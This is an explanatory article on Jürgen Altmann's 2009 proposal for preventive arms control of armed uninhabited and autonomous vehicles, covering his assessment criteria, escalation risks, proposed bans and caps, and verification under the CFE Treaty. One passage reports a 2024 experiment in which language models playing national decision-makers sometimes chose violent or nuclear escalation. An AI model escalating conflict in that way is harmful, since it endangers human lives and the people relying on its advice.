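# Jürgen Altmann's Case for Preventive Arms Control of Armed Uninhabited Vehicles

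## What did Altmann write in 2009, and what is preventive arms control?

Jürgen Altmann is a physicist and peace researcher at TU Dortmund University in Germany who studies new weapons and how treaties can limit them. In 2009 he published "Preventive Arms Control for Uninhabited Military Vehicles", a book chapter on military vehicles for land, water, air and outer space that have no human operator on board. Preventive arms control means agreeing on limits to a military technology before armed forces introduce it. Altmann assessed the vehicles using criteria that German peace researchers had drawn up for new weapons in general, and made preliminary proposals for limits. In the same year he and three colleagues founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which calls for such limits.

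Altmann's chapter appeared in *Ethics and Robotics*, a volume that Rafael Capurro and Michael Nagenborg edited for a Heidelberg publisher. Its chapters cover topics from health-care robots to "emotional agents", and three deal with war (Capurro, 2009). The chapter just before Altmann's, *Robots in War* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2009), begins with the advantages of military robots: they save soldiers' lives, defuse roadside bombs and work in caves or under water. Altmann was more interested in what happens between states once several of them own such machines.

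The copy of the chapter that Altmann posted on his department's website no longer opens, and no other copy seems to be online, so readers have to piece its argument together from his earlier and later work. *Nanotechnology and preventive arms control* (Altmann, 2005) gives the criteria in full. In the interview *Uninhabited Systems and Arms Control* (Altmann, 2010), he referred to the chapter for general ideas on limits and for the effects of armed vehicles on existing treaties. In 2013 he described it as a relatively detailed assessment of armed and unarmed vehicles, and in 2026 he restated the method behind it.

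### Why civilian rules do not carry over to weapons

A government that considers a factory or a chemical dangerous can require a licence, send inspectors and jail offenders. Most people accept this because it keeps them safe. States have no such authority above them. Altmann (2026) explained in *Military technology assessment and preventive arms control* that each state therefore keeps armed forces in case another attacks, and that strengthening them for its own defence increases the threat to others. The others arm as well, and all end up less secure. This is the security dilemma, a concept Altmann takes from a 1950 work by John Herz.

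Even a purely defensive weapon can lead rivals to build more weapons. In 1968 the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe argued that anti-ballistic missile systems could not protect a country from nuclear attack and would lead the United States and the Soviet Union to build more offensive missiles. Two years later Herbert York wrote that American military power was rising steadily while American security was falling, and that the same was true of the Soviet Union.

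Altmann sees arms control, the mutual limitation of weapons and forces, as one solution. He gives it three goals: to avoid war, to limit the damage if war comes, and to save money. These goals can conflict, and he ranks avoiding war first. By that ranking, a weapon that spared civilians but made war more likely would still be a problem.

Treaties are harder to get than domestic safety laws, partly because states must enter them voluntarily and partly because armed forces exist to win if war breaks out, so any limit conflicts with their task. Secrecy is another obstacle. Altmann (2017), in *New Military Technology, International Security and Preventive Arms Control*, described a dilemma in verifying compliance. Without reliable checks, each side suspects the others of cheating and so has a motive to cheat itself. But close inspection may reveal a weapon's weak points, which an enemy could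 exploit in a surprise attack. Negotiators have handled this by combining limited openness with fixed procedures. Under the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty), which capped tanks, combat aircraft and other major weapons, states exchange data once a year and accept inspections at selected sites, with only short notice of which sites will be visited.

### Four steps and ten criteria

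Preventive arms control applies the same bargain earlier. In his 2017 lecture, Altmann divided a weapon's life into research, development, testing, acquisition, use, modernisation and removal from service. A preventive limit takes hold before acquisition. The reason for acting this early comes from the Cold War. Altmann argued in 2005 that the hydrogen bomb, the long-range ballistic missile and the missile with several warheads each made the situation more dangerous, and that it was very difficult to agree on reductions once they were in the arsenals.

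Altmann described the method's four steps in much the same terms in 2005, 2017 and 2026, so the 2009 chapter very probably followed them too. First, researchers use science and engineering to work out what properties the technology would have, how a weapon's effect would travel, and what it would do to a target. Second, they ask how armed forces would probably use it, against what and with which collateral damage, and whether someone might use it in an unusual way. Third, they assess these findings against a list of criteria. Fourth, they work out possible limits and ways to verify them, which includes deciding at which stage a ban should start, what to do about legitimate uses, and how far the rules must reach into civilian industry. Ideally, governments then take up the proposal and negotiate a treaty.

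Altmann credits the criteria to a 2001 article by Götz Neuneck and Christian Mölling. There are ten, in three groups.

| Group | What the criteria require |
|---|---|
| Arms control, disarmament and international law | No danger to existing or intended treaties; respect for international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict; no usefulness for weapons of mass destruction |
| Stability | No destabilising of the military situation; no technological arms race; no spread of military technology, substances or knowledge, either to more countries ("horizontal") or into bigger and newer arsenals ("vertical") |
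| Humans, environment and society | No danger to people; none to the environment and sustainable development; none to the development of societal and political systems; none to society's infrastructure |

In 2005, Altmann defined a stable military situation as one in which neither side can expect to succeed by starting a war. In a crisis, the concern is surprise attack. A side that fears losing much of its force to a first strike is under pressure to strike first, and if both sides feel this pressure, the situation is highly unstable. The third group mostly concerns peacetime, such as accidents during testing or weapons that reach criminals. Harm to people in war falls under humanitarian law in the first group.

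Altmann wrote in 2026 that researchers need to go on to consider limits if the assessment is negative in at least one dimension. When he applied the list of criteria to nanotechnology, the engineering of structures smaller than about 100 nanometres, he found arms-race motives behind practically all the potential military uses and reason to fear proliferation in every area. Those two criteria alone would have required researchers to consider limits on almost every use, yet the 2005 report recommended limits in just seven areas. So most of the selection happens in the fourth step, where researchers weigh legitimate uses and the chances of verification, and the criteria help little with that. Altmann conceded that some arbitrariness is unavoidable in marking an application as negative, neutral or positive. The list is more convincing as a safeguard against overlooking a kind of harm than as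 a pass-fail test for weapons.

### Precedents

States have accepted preventive limits before. Altmann lists the treaties on Antarctica (1959) and outer space (1967), the partial and comprehensive nuclear test bans (1963 and 1996), the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), and the conventions on biological weapons (1972), environmental modification (1977) and chemical weapons (1993). He also includes the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which bound the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, from 1972 to 2002.

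His list also includes the 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, part of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which governments would later discuss autonomous weapons. States that join the protocol may not use lasers designed to blind people permanently, or transfer them to anyone. Governments agreed on this ban before such lasers had become ordinary military equipment. The ban is narrow in that it does not cover research and development, whereas the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions also forbid development.

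These treaties show that governments can give up a weapon early, sometimes before anyone has built it. But Altmann acknowledges that the arms race in weapons quality "was not significantly slowed down" during the Cold War or after it. He gives missile defence as an example. Scientists' warnings helped bring about the 1972 treaty, which strictly limited defensive systems, but governments still went ahead with missiles that carried several warheads.

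Another objection was that preventive arms control was outdated. By 2005 many people saw terrorists and failed states as the main threat, and these could hardly be partners in a treaty. Altmann answered that such groups were unlikely to develop advanced weapons themselves and would more probably get them from countries that had, so limits among those countries would also keep the weapons from terrorists. He added that the United States, Russia and China still trained their forces for war with one another, and that even allies feel pressure to keep up with the leading partner's technology.

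### From microsystems to armed drones

Altmann started out working on how to verify disarmament agreements. Workgroup Physics and Disarmament's *Publications* lists field measurements from 1989 in which he and colleagues recorded the sound and ground vibration of NATO vehicles at Baumholder in West Germany and of Warsaw Pact vehicles at Doksy in Czechoslovakia. They wanted to develop an automatic sensor that could help monitor such an agreement.

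Altmann came to military robots through his work on microsystems technology, which makes miniature sensors and moving parts. This work was his share of joint projects on preventive arms control that FONAS, a German association of scientists working on disarmament, ran in 2000 and 2001. Altmann recalled in 2010 that the robots that came up there were "mostly small and very small ones". His study appeared in 2001. He then worked on nanotechnology, publishing articles in 2004, the report in 2005 and a book in 2006, and this work covered vehicles from large to extremely small. Four years before the chapter, the 2005 report already called for a ban on armed autonomous systems or, failing that, for a human to make the decision to release a weapon. This became the best-known demand of his later work on robots.

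The German parliament then commissioned an expert study of uninhabited military systems, which Altmann and five co-authors delivered in September 2008. It was published five years later in *Stand und Perspektiven der militärischen Nutzung von unbemannten Systemen* (Altmann, Alwardt and colleagues, 2013). In 2009 the German Foundation for Peace Research funded his 18-month project on armed uninhabited systems, to forecast their technical properties for the next twenty years, assess them under the criteria and analyse possible limits. The chapter came between the study and the project. In the 2010 interview he spoke of "a detailed analysis still pending", which suggests that the chapter was a first assessment more than a finished programme.

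Uninhabited aircraft were common at that time, but few were armed. Altmann and colleagues counted about 50 countries that produced them, mainly for reconnaissance, and 20 that exported them. They put worldwide turnover for uninhabited systems in 2006, excluding satellites, at about 4.1 billion euros, 83% of it military. In 2010 Altmann spoke of a "US near-monopoly" in armed uninhabited aircraft. American and British forces were carrying out attacks by remote control, with a human operator watching video from an aircraft that might be thousands of kilometres away before releasing the weapon. British Pugwash's *Armed robots and military nanotechnology* (2010), a summary of a talk he gave in London that May, names the Predator and the Reaper as the American drones in use. It also mentions US plans to develop air, surface and underwater vehicles through 2034, though the Pentagon had already cancelled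 some of the more ambitious ones.

According to the 2008 study, military planners explicitly intended to arm vehicles in every medium and eventually let them aim and fire autonomously, moving slowly at first because of the legal and political difficulties. Altmann and colleagues could imagine many situations in which waiting for a human would take too long. They also expected that for at least 20 years no machine would be able to distinguish combatants from civilians except in very simple situations. They thought that without international controls, armed aircraft would spread widely after a delay of perhaps ten years.

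### What counts as an armed uninhabited vehicle

The following definitions, which Altmann published in 2013, may differ in wording from those in the chapter. A vehicle is an object, at least partly artificial, that can move on land, at sea, in the air or in outer space and can carry something. It is uninhabited if it carries no human operator. It is armed if it carries a weapon or acts as one, like a drone that destroys its target by crashing into it. An armed vehicle is autonomous if it can select and attack targets with no human decision beyond a general authorisation. Altmann prefers "uninhabited" to "unmanned" because it is gender-neutral. He avoids "robot" because the word suggests a humanoid and also covers fixed factory machines.

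These definitions include cruise missiles, ballistic missiles, torpedoes and satellites, which the US Department of Defense excluded from its definition of an unmanned vehicle. Altmann thought the exclusion was arbitrary, because an expendable drone launched from a rail has much in common with a cruise missile. But armed forces had owned cruise missiles and torpedoes for decades, so it was too late to limit those preventively. He therefore aimed his proposals mainly at new types, but kept the old ones in the definition to avoid loopholes.

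Fixed guns fall outside the definition because they do not move. Fixed armed robots already stood at the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea, but Altmann thought they raised much smaller problems than mobile systems. The term "autonomous weapon system", which later became usual in diplomacy, covers them as well. The phrase "at least partly artificial" leaves room for living things. The 2005 report had listed rats, birds, fish and insects, steered through contacts to their nerves or brains, as possible carriers of a small explosive charge. Altmann left open how much implanted hardware turns an animal into a vehicle.

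## Why did he think armed uninhabited vehicles were dangerous?

Altmann found dangers under criteria in all three groups on his list. In a 2013 summary of the results, which drew on the 2009 chapter and a second one from 2012, he concluded that most of the dangers outweighed the military advantages. Since he ranks avoiding war first among the goals of arms control, the most serious danger is that two states might end up in a war that neither had chosen.

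Altmann acknowledged that these vehicles have advantages. An armed drone can direct its attack better than artillery. Its operator sees the target area live and can react if the scene changes, which may spare civilians. The side that uses such vehicles also puts fewer of its own soldiers at risk. But he pointed out in 2010 that once both sides have drones and jam each other's radio links, the operators see much less.

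### Treaties and nuclear weapons

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty to give up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Altmann expected that a country introducing a nuclear-armed drone with such a range would say that the treaty didn't cover it because it was not a cruise missile. If countries outside the treaty built such drones, he doubted that Washington and Moscow would keep to it for long. He also thought that new vehicles that glide through the atmosphere for much of their flight could escape the rules on ballistic missiles in New START, the 2010 treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces.

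Neither treaty is still in force. The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden cruise missile. Russia had made accusations in return, including that American armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, which the United States denied. The dispute over definitions that Altmann had predicted therefore did occur, though it concerned conventionally armed drones and did not end the treaty. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. That May, in *Thesen zur Anhörung „Die Zukunft der globalen Abrüstungs- und Rüstungskontrollarchitektur“*, a paper for a hearing in the German parliament, Altmann (2023) wrote that it was unclear what would follow the treaty. New START expired in February 2026 with no successor.

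This part of his case therefore no longer applies to what it was originally about. But the criterion also covers treaties that states intend to make, and nuclear-armed drones would complicate any new one. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a study of automation in nuclear forces, attackers could also hack an uninhabited vehicle carrying nuclear weapons, or its owner could lose control of it.

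### Arms racing, proliferation and terrorism

By 2013 Altmann thought an arms race in armed drones had already begun, and he expected one in land and sea vehicles to follow. Each new deployment would lead others to work on defences, which would lead to better drones.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Altmann and Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, explained why autonomy would spread more easily than earlier military breakthroughs. A nuclear weapon needs ores, centrifuges and a large state programme, whereas autonomy is mostly software, which others can copy or steal, and much of the hardware comes from civilian industry. The price of the laser sensors in self-driving cars had recently fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars. The number of countries with armed drones rose from two in 2001 to ten in 2016.

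They also quoted Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, on the pressure to follow a rival. In March 2016 Work said that the United States would not let machines decide to kill, except where events move faster than people can react. But he added that a competitor might be more willing to do so, and that the United States would then have to decide how best to compete. *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* (Wilmes and van Waas, 2024) later modelled such a race between two hypothetical nations, one dominant and one rising. Because the nations are hypothetical, Work's remark is better evidence that the pressure exists.

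Altmann feared that criminals and terrorists could use small drones to kill prominent people or spread biological agents. He thought that limits among states would also keep such weapons from terrorists, but events have only partly supported this view. Altmann and Sauer noted that Hamas, Hezbollah and the Islamic State had already used armed drones. The Islamic State built many of its own from commercial models, which a treaty limiting armies' weapons would not have prevented.

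### Two fleets at close range

In Altmann's main example of instability, two fleets of armed uninhabited vehicles watch each other at short distance during a crisis, both on high alert. A coordinated first attack could destroy many of the opponent's vehicles, so each side has reason to fire at any sign that the other is about to. A false sign could lead one side's warning system to trigger its weapons. Their fire would then set off the other side's warning system, starting a war that neither government ordered.

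A simple calculation shows how strong the pressure to fire first can be. Let *q* be the probability that the other fleet is about to attack, *L* the extra loss from being hit first, and *W* the harm from starting a battle that nobody wanted. Firing first is the better choice if *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *L*). A government that counts the whole war in *W* might set it at nine times *L*, and would then need to be more than 90% sure of an attack before firing. A program written to save the fleet might count only wasted ammunition and a few lost machines. If it sets *W* at a quarter of *L*, it fires once the probability of an attack exceeds 20%.

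Only part of this sequence depends on autonomous attack:

| Step | With remote control | With autonomous attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fleets move close together | Likely, because no crew is at risk | Equally likely |
| Striking first pays | Yes | Yes, and more so if a fast swarm can destroy most of the other fleet |
| A false signal arrives | Yes; jamming and delayed video add to the doubt | Yes; sensors or software can misread the scene |
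| A vehicle fires before anyone has checked the signal | Only if an operator fires in haste | Yes, if the program allows it |
| The other fleet fires back | After a human decision | Within a fraction of a second |

Remote control is therefore enough to create a dangerous standoff, but a human operator can still decide to wait. If the vehicles attack autonomously, no human can make that decision. A side that fears losing its fleet while its operators think has a strong reason to switch to autonomous attack, because it is faster.

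Altmann and Sauer supported the example with two sets of cases. During the Cold War and afterwards, American and Soviet warning systems gave several false alarms of nuclear attack. Sunlight reflected off clouds caused one, and a training tape loaded by accident caused another. Officers checked again and held back. They had time because a ballistic missile needed 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and a bomber several hours.

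The other cases come from commerce. In 2011 the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was priced at $23.7 million. Automated high-speed trading played an essential role in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share prices in New York collapsed until automatic circuit breakers suspended trading. No authority could impose such a halt on hostile states. Because each side keeps its software secret, armed forces also can't test beforehand how their software will react to an enemy's.

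These cases show that the mechanism is possible, but not how likely it is. The sellers had little reason to guard against an absurd price, whereas armed forces have strong reasons to guard against an unwanted battle. Altmann and Sauer mentioned one such reason: autonomous weapons might destroy their own side's forces faster than anyone could step in, which encourages commanders to keep humans involved. The historical record is also somewhat reassuring, since *A Stable Nuclear Future?* mentions no known case of an accidental war, though it does mention unintended escalation before and during conflicts. The two-fleets mechanism also applies only if both sides have autonomous weapons, as Altmann and Sauer said.

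### Deliberate surprise attack

Such vehicles could also lead to war by making a deliberate attack easier. In his 2013 summary, Altmann warned that some drones could fly deep into enemy territory with little chance of being detected and attack with precision. Altmann and Sauer added that swarms are cheap, keep the attacker's soldiers out of danger and are hard to stop because they come from many directions at once. In October 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 very small drones called Perdix. A drone of that size can carry at most a few hundred grams, but even that could be enough to kill a political leader or damage an antenna.

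The danger is greatest if the targets are nuclear missiles, submarines or command posts, because the pressure to strike first then extends to nuclear weapons. Altmann and Sauer argued that the possibility of an attack on these targets would increase distrust, even if the attacker had little confidence in its success.

Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025) came to a similar conclusion in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. They wrote that autonomous systems that can threaten nuclear forces may undermine a state's ability to retaliate, and so its confidence that it can safely wait. They also warned that military AI outside the nuclear forces can shorten the time for decisions, and that advice from an opaque program can bias a leader towards acting. Altmann cited their study in 2026 when he listed shorter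 warning times among the dangers of military AI.

The brief conflict between India and Pakistan in 2025 shows how conventional attacks can raise the risk of nuclear escalation. Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI report highlights growing nuclear threat as modernisation accelerates* quotes the SIPRI researcher Matt Korda, who said that strikes on nuclear-related military sites, together with disinformation from third parties, had risked turning the conflict into a nuclear crisis. This supports Altmann's concern about the targets more than his concern about autonomy, since missiles launched by human crews can hit the same sites.

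### What simulations and wargames add

Lemke, Altmann and Degeling (2022) simulated the two-fleets example in *Crisis escalation from autonomous weapon systems*, using an agent-based model in which each vehicle is a small program that follows its own rules. One fleet patrols the edge of a protected area while another moves about outside. A patrolling vehicle shoots if it senses an attack on itself or if a vehicle of the other fleet enters the area. It can shoot by mistake if it detects an attack that is not happening or if position errors make it seem that a vehicle has entered the area. Lemke and colleagues varied the size of these errors and calculated the probability that the crisis would escalate into war.

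Even if a sensor rarely errs on one vehicle, false alarms can become likely across a fleet in a long crisis. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 100 vehicles has one chance in 10,000 per hour of wrongly detecting an attack, and that the errors are independent. The probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9999²⁴⁰⁰, or about 21%, in a day, and about 81% in a week.

The simulation cannot show whether armed forces would write such rules. The vehicles shoot because the modellers programmed them to, and a navy might instead order its vehicles to retreat or to absorb the first shot. The simulation also counts the outbreak of shooting as the start of a war, although two governments might lose some machines and then stop fighting.

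In 2020 RAND, an American research organisation that works largely for the US government, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which reports on a wargame with human players. The players set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal how determined they were, and the speed of those systems then led to escalation that the players had not intended. This is the closest thing to a test of Altmann's argument. It also adds a risk that the simulation leaves out, that leaders may hand over control on purpose, as a threat, and then be unable to take it back in time. But players know that nobody will die, and a game cannot give the probability of war in a real crisis.

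*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Rivera and colleagues had five language models act as national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common than escalating ones, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or even nuclear escalation. The models were standard products, not military systems, so the experiment provides little evidence about vehicles. It does suggest that moving a decision from the vehicle to an AI adviser at headquarters would not remove the risk of escalation.

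All this evidence is artificial. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the same objection to the wider debate: scholars have hardly tested the claim that AI is destabilising. Still, the simulation and the game do show that the chain of events is coherent and that people can set it off without meaning to.

### Could empty vehicles make a crisis safer?

There is also an argument that vehicles without crews are not escalatory because they put fewer personnel at risk. An article on The Forge, an Australian defence website, describes this view but argues the opposite. An incident in June 2019 supports the view. Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He would have found it much harder to call off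 the strike if the aircraft had carried a crew.

Altmann argued that using force becomes politically easier when it puts none of a state's own soldiers at risk. He told the German parliament in 2019 that this was already true of remotely controlled weapons in democracies. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) makes a similar argument and adds that the weaker side may turn to terrorism because it can no longer deter the attacker by killing soldiers.

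The German parliament's technology assessment office, TAB, thought this argument much weaker between opponents of equal strength, because an attacker must expect retaliation, and perhaps escalation with an uncertain outcome, however few soldiers it sends. That seems right, so easier wars are mainly a danger when a strong state faces a weak one, while the two-fleets mechanism is mainly a danger between equals.

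The Iranian case does not refute the two-fleets example, because only one aircraft was lost and a president had hours to think. If vehicles return fire by themselves, the exchange may be over before any leader can choose restraint. But the case is a reason not to treat a battle between machines as already a war, because leaders on both sides could still decide that the machines they lost were not worth human lives.

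### Can a machine obey the laws of war?

International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, and to refrain from attacking if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. Altmann doubted that even remotely controlled attacks met these requirements. American drones had often killed civilians in Afghanistan, Iraq and Pakistan, and a video image taken from far away does not let an operator identify a person or reliably recognise a weapon. Soldiers on the ground can check identities, search for weapons or arrest someone, whereas an armed aircraft can only attack. Altmann admitted that the same is true of aircraft with pilots, so much of this objection applies to air attacks in general.

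His objection to autonomous attack was different. Judging proportionality means understanding a complicated scene, and he did not think a computer could do it.

The best-known reply comes from the American roboticist Ronald Arkin. Dabringer interviewed both him and Altmann for the 2010 volume *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*. Arkin argues that machines need only behave better than soldiers, not perfectly. Soldiers get frightened, angry and tired, and some commit crimes, while a robot feels no fear or stress. Since a robot doesn't need to protect itself, it can hold its fire until it has confirmed that the person in front of it is an enemy. If such a machine killed fewer civilians, refusing to use it would lead to more deaths. But in 2009 Arkin wrote that it was "too early to tell" whether his own research would succeed.

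Altmann accepted in 2010 that if robots one day consistently performed better than humans, one could argue that humanitarian law and the ethics of war would even demand replacing the humans. His disagreement with Arkin was about timing. He thought machines would probably not match a capable human commander for one or two decades, and feared that military pressure would bring them into use earlier. As evidence for this estimate, he cited fifty years of slow progress in AI and the RoboCup project's goal of having humanoid robots beat the football World Cup winners by the middle of the century.

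His forecast extends to between 2020 and 2030. It relied on slow progress, which has ended, so the date is less reliable than it was in 2010. His fear of early use has held up better. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, reports that the Israeli system Lavender scores residents on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and officers set the score above which a person can become a target. Lavender does not fire anything, so it is not an autonomous weapon. But an officer who sets the threshold makes one general decision about many people, which comes close to the "general authorisation" in Altmann's definition of autonomous attack. Whether a human decision remains depends on how carefully someone examines each name before the strike.

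The same survey describes the Pentagon's Replicator programme, which aimed to deploy thousands of autonomous drones by 2025. In *Automated drone swarms, the beginning of AI-driven warfare*, Steinbrecher (2026) reported for the German broadcaster DW that AI can join drones into a single swarm that attacks quickly and makes decisions autonomously. Armed forces are adopting these systems for their speed and numbers. Their adoption is not evidence that the systems meet Altmann's condition for trusting them, which was that they could weigh civilian harm as a good commander would.

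If machines do meet that condition, his legal argument against them fails by his own account. The false-alarm argument also weakens, because better sensors and judgement mean fewer errors. But even if a machine could identify combatants perfectly, its fleet would still gain by shooting first, and it would still face enemy software that nobody on its side could test. Better machines would make a surprise attack more tempting and give rivals more reason to catch up. Terrorists could leave out the software that keeps a machine within the law.

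Altmann's concerns extended beyond weapons. In the 2010 interview, he said that AI at or above the human level could bring existential dangers, and that humanity might rationally decide to prohibit its development. He thought enforcing such a ban might require a democratically controlled world authority with a monopoly on legitimate force, because states that rely on their own armies would resist the inspections.

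## What limits did he propose, and could compliance be checked?

Altmann wanted to ban armed uninhabited vehicles altogether. If states refused, he proposed banning the most dangerous kinds and capping the numbers of the rest. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, the physicist Mark Gubrud recalls that he and Altmann called in 2004 for a ban on autonomous "killer robots" and for a human to decide on each attack. By 2006 Altmann preferred a general ban but proposed four narrower ones as a fallback, covering autonomous attack, small vehicles, new kinds of nuclear-weapon carrier and space weapons. He later described the recommendations in the 2009 chapter as preliminary and similar to these earlier ones.

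Altmann's detailed scheme dates from 2013, when he worked out which treaties already covered such vehicles, what numerical limits might look like and how inspectors could check them. The weight classes and the rules on recording attacks described below may therefore not appear in the 2009 chapter.

### From a full ban to numerical limits

In 2013 only the United States, Israel, Britain and Iran seemed to have deployed armed drones, so most countries would have been covered by a full ban before they had any. Inspectors could have checked compliance without reading any software. They would look for bomb bays and mounting points under the wings on aircraft, and for machine guns on ground vehicles and boats, and check that nobody tested or practised releasing weapons. But Altmann did not expect the United States or Britain to give up weapons they were using, and thought that Russia, China and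 other European countries would then keep the option of arming drones too. He suspected that only a catastrophic attack might change their minds.

His fallback was a set of separate limits:

| Vehicle or use | Limit | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous attack | Ban | A new rule in humanitarian law would require a human decision for each weapon release |
| Nuclear-armed vehicles | No new kinds | No uninhabited aircraft would replace crewed bombers; existing missiles would be part of nuclear disarmament |
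| Armed vehicles in outer space | Ban | Part of a general ban on space weapons |
| Armed vehicles that fly both in the atmosphere and in space | Ban | A treaty worldwide or among space-faring states |
| Vehicles smaller than 0.2–0.5 m | Ban, armed or not | Includes civilian vehicles, with narrow exceptions such as searching collapsed buildings |
| Other remotely controlled armed vehicles on land and in the air | Numerical caps | Worldwide or by region, in weight classes |
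| Armed vehicles at sea | No specific cap yet | Informal restraint for surface boats; underwater vehicles left to naval arms control |

Altmann gave surface boats low priority because those in development were under 15 metres long and lightly armed. He said states should seek specific limits if this changed. It has since changed, as Ukraine has sunk Russian warships in the Black Sea with small uninhabited boats full of explosives.

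The rule on autonomous attack would prevent one soldier from releasing a whole swarm with a single order, an ability that accounts for much of the appeal of swarms. In 2010 Altmann called a human decision for each weapon use the minimum requirement. He also wanted remotely controlled vehicles to destroy themselves if they lost contact with their operators. An army whose enemy jammed its radio links would lose vehicles this way, and if the losses continued, it would be tempted to let the vehicles finish the attack alone.

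Altmann exempted weapons that armed forces had long owned, so that agreement could be reached quickly. States could keep existing ballistic and cruise missiles with pre-programmed targets. They could also keep weapons that fire automatically or search for a target, provided the weapons existed in 2000, their targets are easy to recognise, and a human could not react in time. These are mainly torpedoes and close-range defences for ships and against aircraft.

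*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) describes a similar exemption without the cut-off year. It would allow strictly defensive systems that protect places or vehicles with people in them, if a human would be too slow to respond, the systems are under human supervision, and they never target people. This exemption is easier to justify in principle, but it leaves room for new weapons because more defences will qualify as attacks get too fast for humans to respond.

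### What the CFE Treaty covered

Altmann modelled his numerical caps on the CFE Treaty, which limited tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Its negotiators foresaw uninhabited combat vehicles and deliberately wrote definitions that do not depend on a crew. ICRAC's (2013) summary of Altmann's scheme emphasised that most land and air vehicles in Europe already fell under these definitions.

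However, the treaty's definitions leave out some armed vehicles. A three-tonne tracked robot with a 75 mm gun would be too light to count as a battle tank, which must weigh at least 16.5 tonnes, or a "heavy armament combat vehicle", which must weigh at least 6. The treaty's other armoured combat vehicles are designed to carry infantry, and this robot is not. A state could therefore deploy as many of these robots as it liked. If the same robot carried a 120 mm mortar, it would count as artillery, because that category has a minimum calibre but no minimum weight.

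The treaty defines a combat aircraft as an armed aircraft with fixed or variable wings that is equipped to engage targets, and sets no minimum size. A two-kilogram aeroplane carrying a tiny bomb would therefore count the same as a 15-tonne fighter. Each alliance was allowed 6,800 combat aircraft, so an alliance with 7,000 of these small aeroplanes would have exceeded its limit even without any fighters. Altmann thought states would refuse to trade fighters for small drones and would demand separate, much higher limits for them. Among rotorcraft, the treaty caps only attack helicopters, which must have guided weapons and an integrated aiming system, so a small quadcopter that just drops grenades would probably not count.

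Altmann suggested closing these gaps by classing vehicles by their weight without fuel or weapons. The boundaries would be at 100 and 1,000 kg for ground vehicles and fixed-wing aircraft, and at 50 and 500 kg for helicopters. The three-tonne robot would then count in the heaviest class of ground vehicles, and the two-kilogram aeroplane in the lightest class of aircraft. He expected governments to ask for thousands or tens of thousands of light aircraft. Because large numbers make a surprise attack easier, he wanted the limits for light classes to be at most a few times those for full-size aircraft. Range, payload and endurance would describe a vehicle's military value better than its weight does, but inspectors can check weight with portable scales.

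The treaty was already in trouble when Altmann proposed to build on it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Vehicle & Aircraft Holdings within the scope of the Conventional Armed Forces* (2017) states that no Russian data had been available since Russia suspended the treaty on 12 December 2007. The other members kept exchanging figures. Turkey, for example, declared 2,807 artillery pieces in 2017, down from 3,208 the year before. According to DW, Russia announced in 2015 that it intended to leave completely, and it left on 7 November 2023. NATO said the same day that its members would suspend the treaty "for as long as necessary". In *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States' Suspension*, Sullivan (2023) said the American suspension would take effect on 7 December.

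No replacement for the treaty is in sight. Sputnik Brasil's *Rússia afirma que crise de segurança inviabiliza diálogo sobre armas* (2026), a Russian state media report from December, quotes the Russian delegate Yulia Zhdanova ruling out talks with the West on conventional arms unless the talks address the causes of the security crisis. Altmann's definitions and weight classes would still be useful to negotiators, but the treaty he wanted to add them to no longer limits anyone's forces in practice.

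### Why export controls were not enough

States can also try to slow the spread of armed drones by refusing to sell them. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, 34 countries had agreed not to export missiles and drones that can carry 500 kg over at least 300 km, except in rare cases. A looser rule covers drones of any payload or range that can spray aerosols, since they could spread chemical or biological agents. Members may export these after reviewing each case. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional weapons and some civilian goods with military uses.

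Altmann thought these export controls helped but had two basic faults. Some important producers do not take part, and the members do not limit their own weapons. He considered export controls truly effective only as part of a ban that applies to everyone, as with biological and chemical weapons. A country is more likely to accept that it cannot buy a weapon if the seller may not have it either.

Later experience supports him. Alwardt (2021), in *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems*, wrote that commercial interest in selling drones had been eroding the export control regimes for years and that states can hardly track the civilian components used in drones. An embargo on complete weapons does little to stop a buyer who can assemble them from parts.

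### The software switch

Altmann wanted to check the numerical caps with methods that states already used, mainly satellites, observation flights and on-site inspections. Inspectors would also visit test ranges, training grounds and sites with similar unarmed vehicles. For very small vehicles, he wanted magnifying equipment and "challenge inspections", which a state can demand at any site it finds suspicious, including civilian ones. It is doubtful that governments would use that right much. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, but none has ever been carried out.

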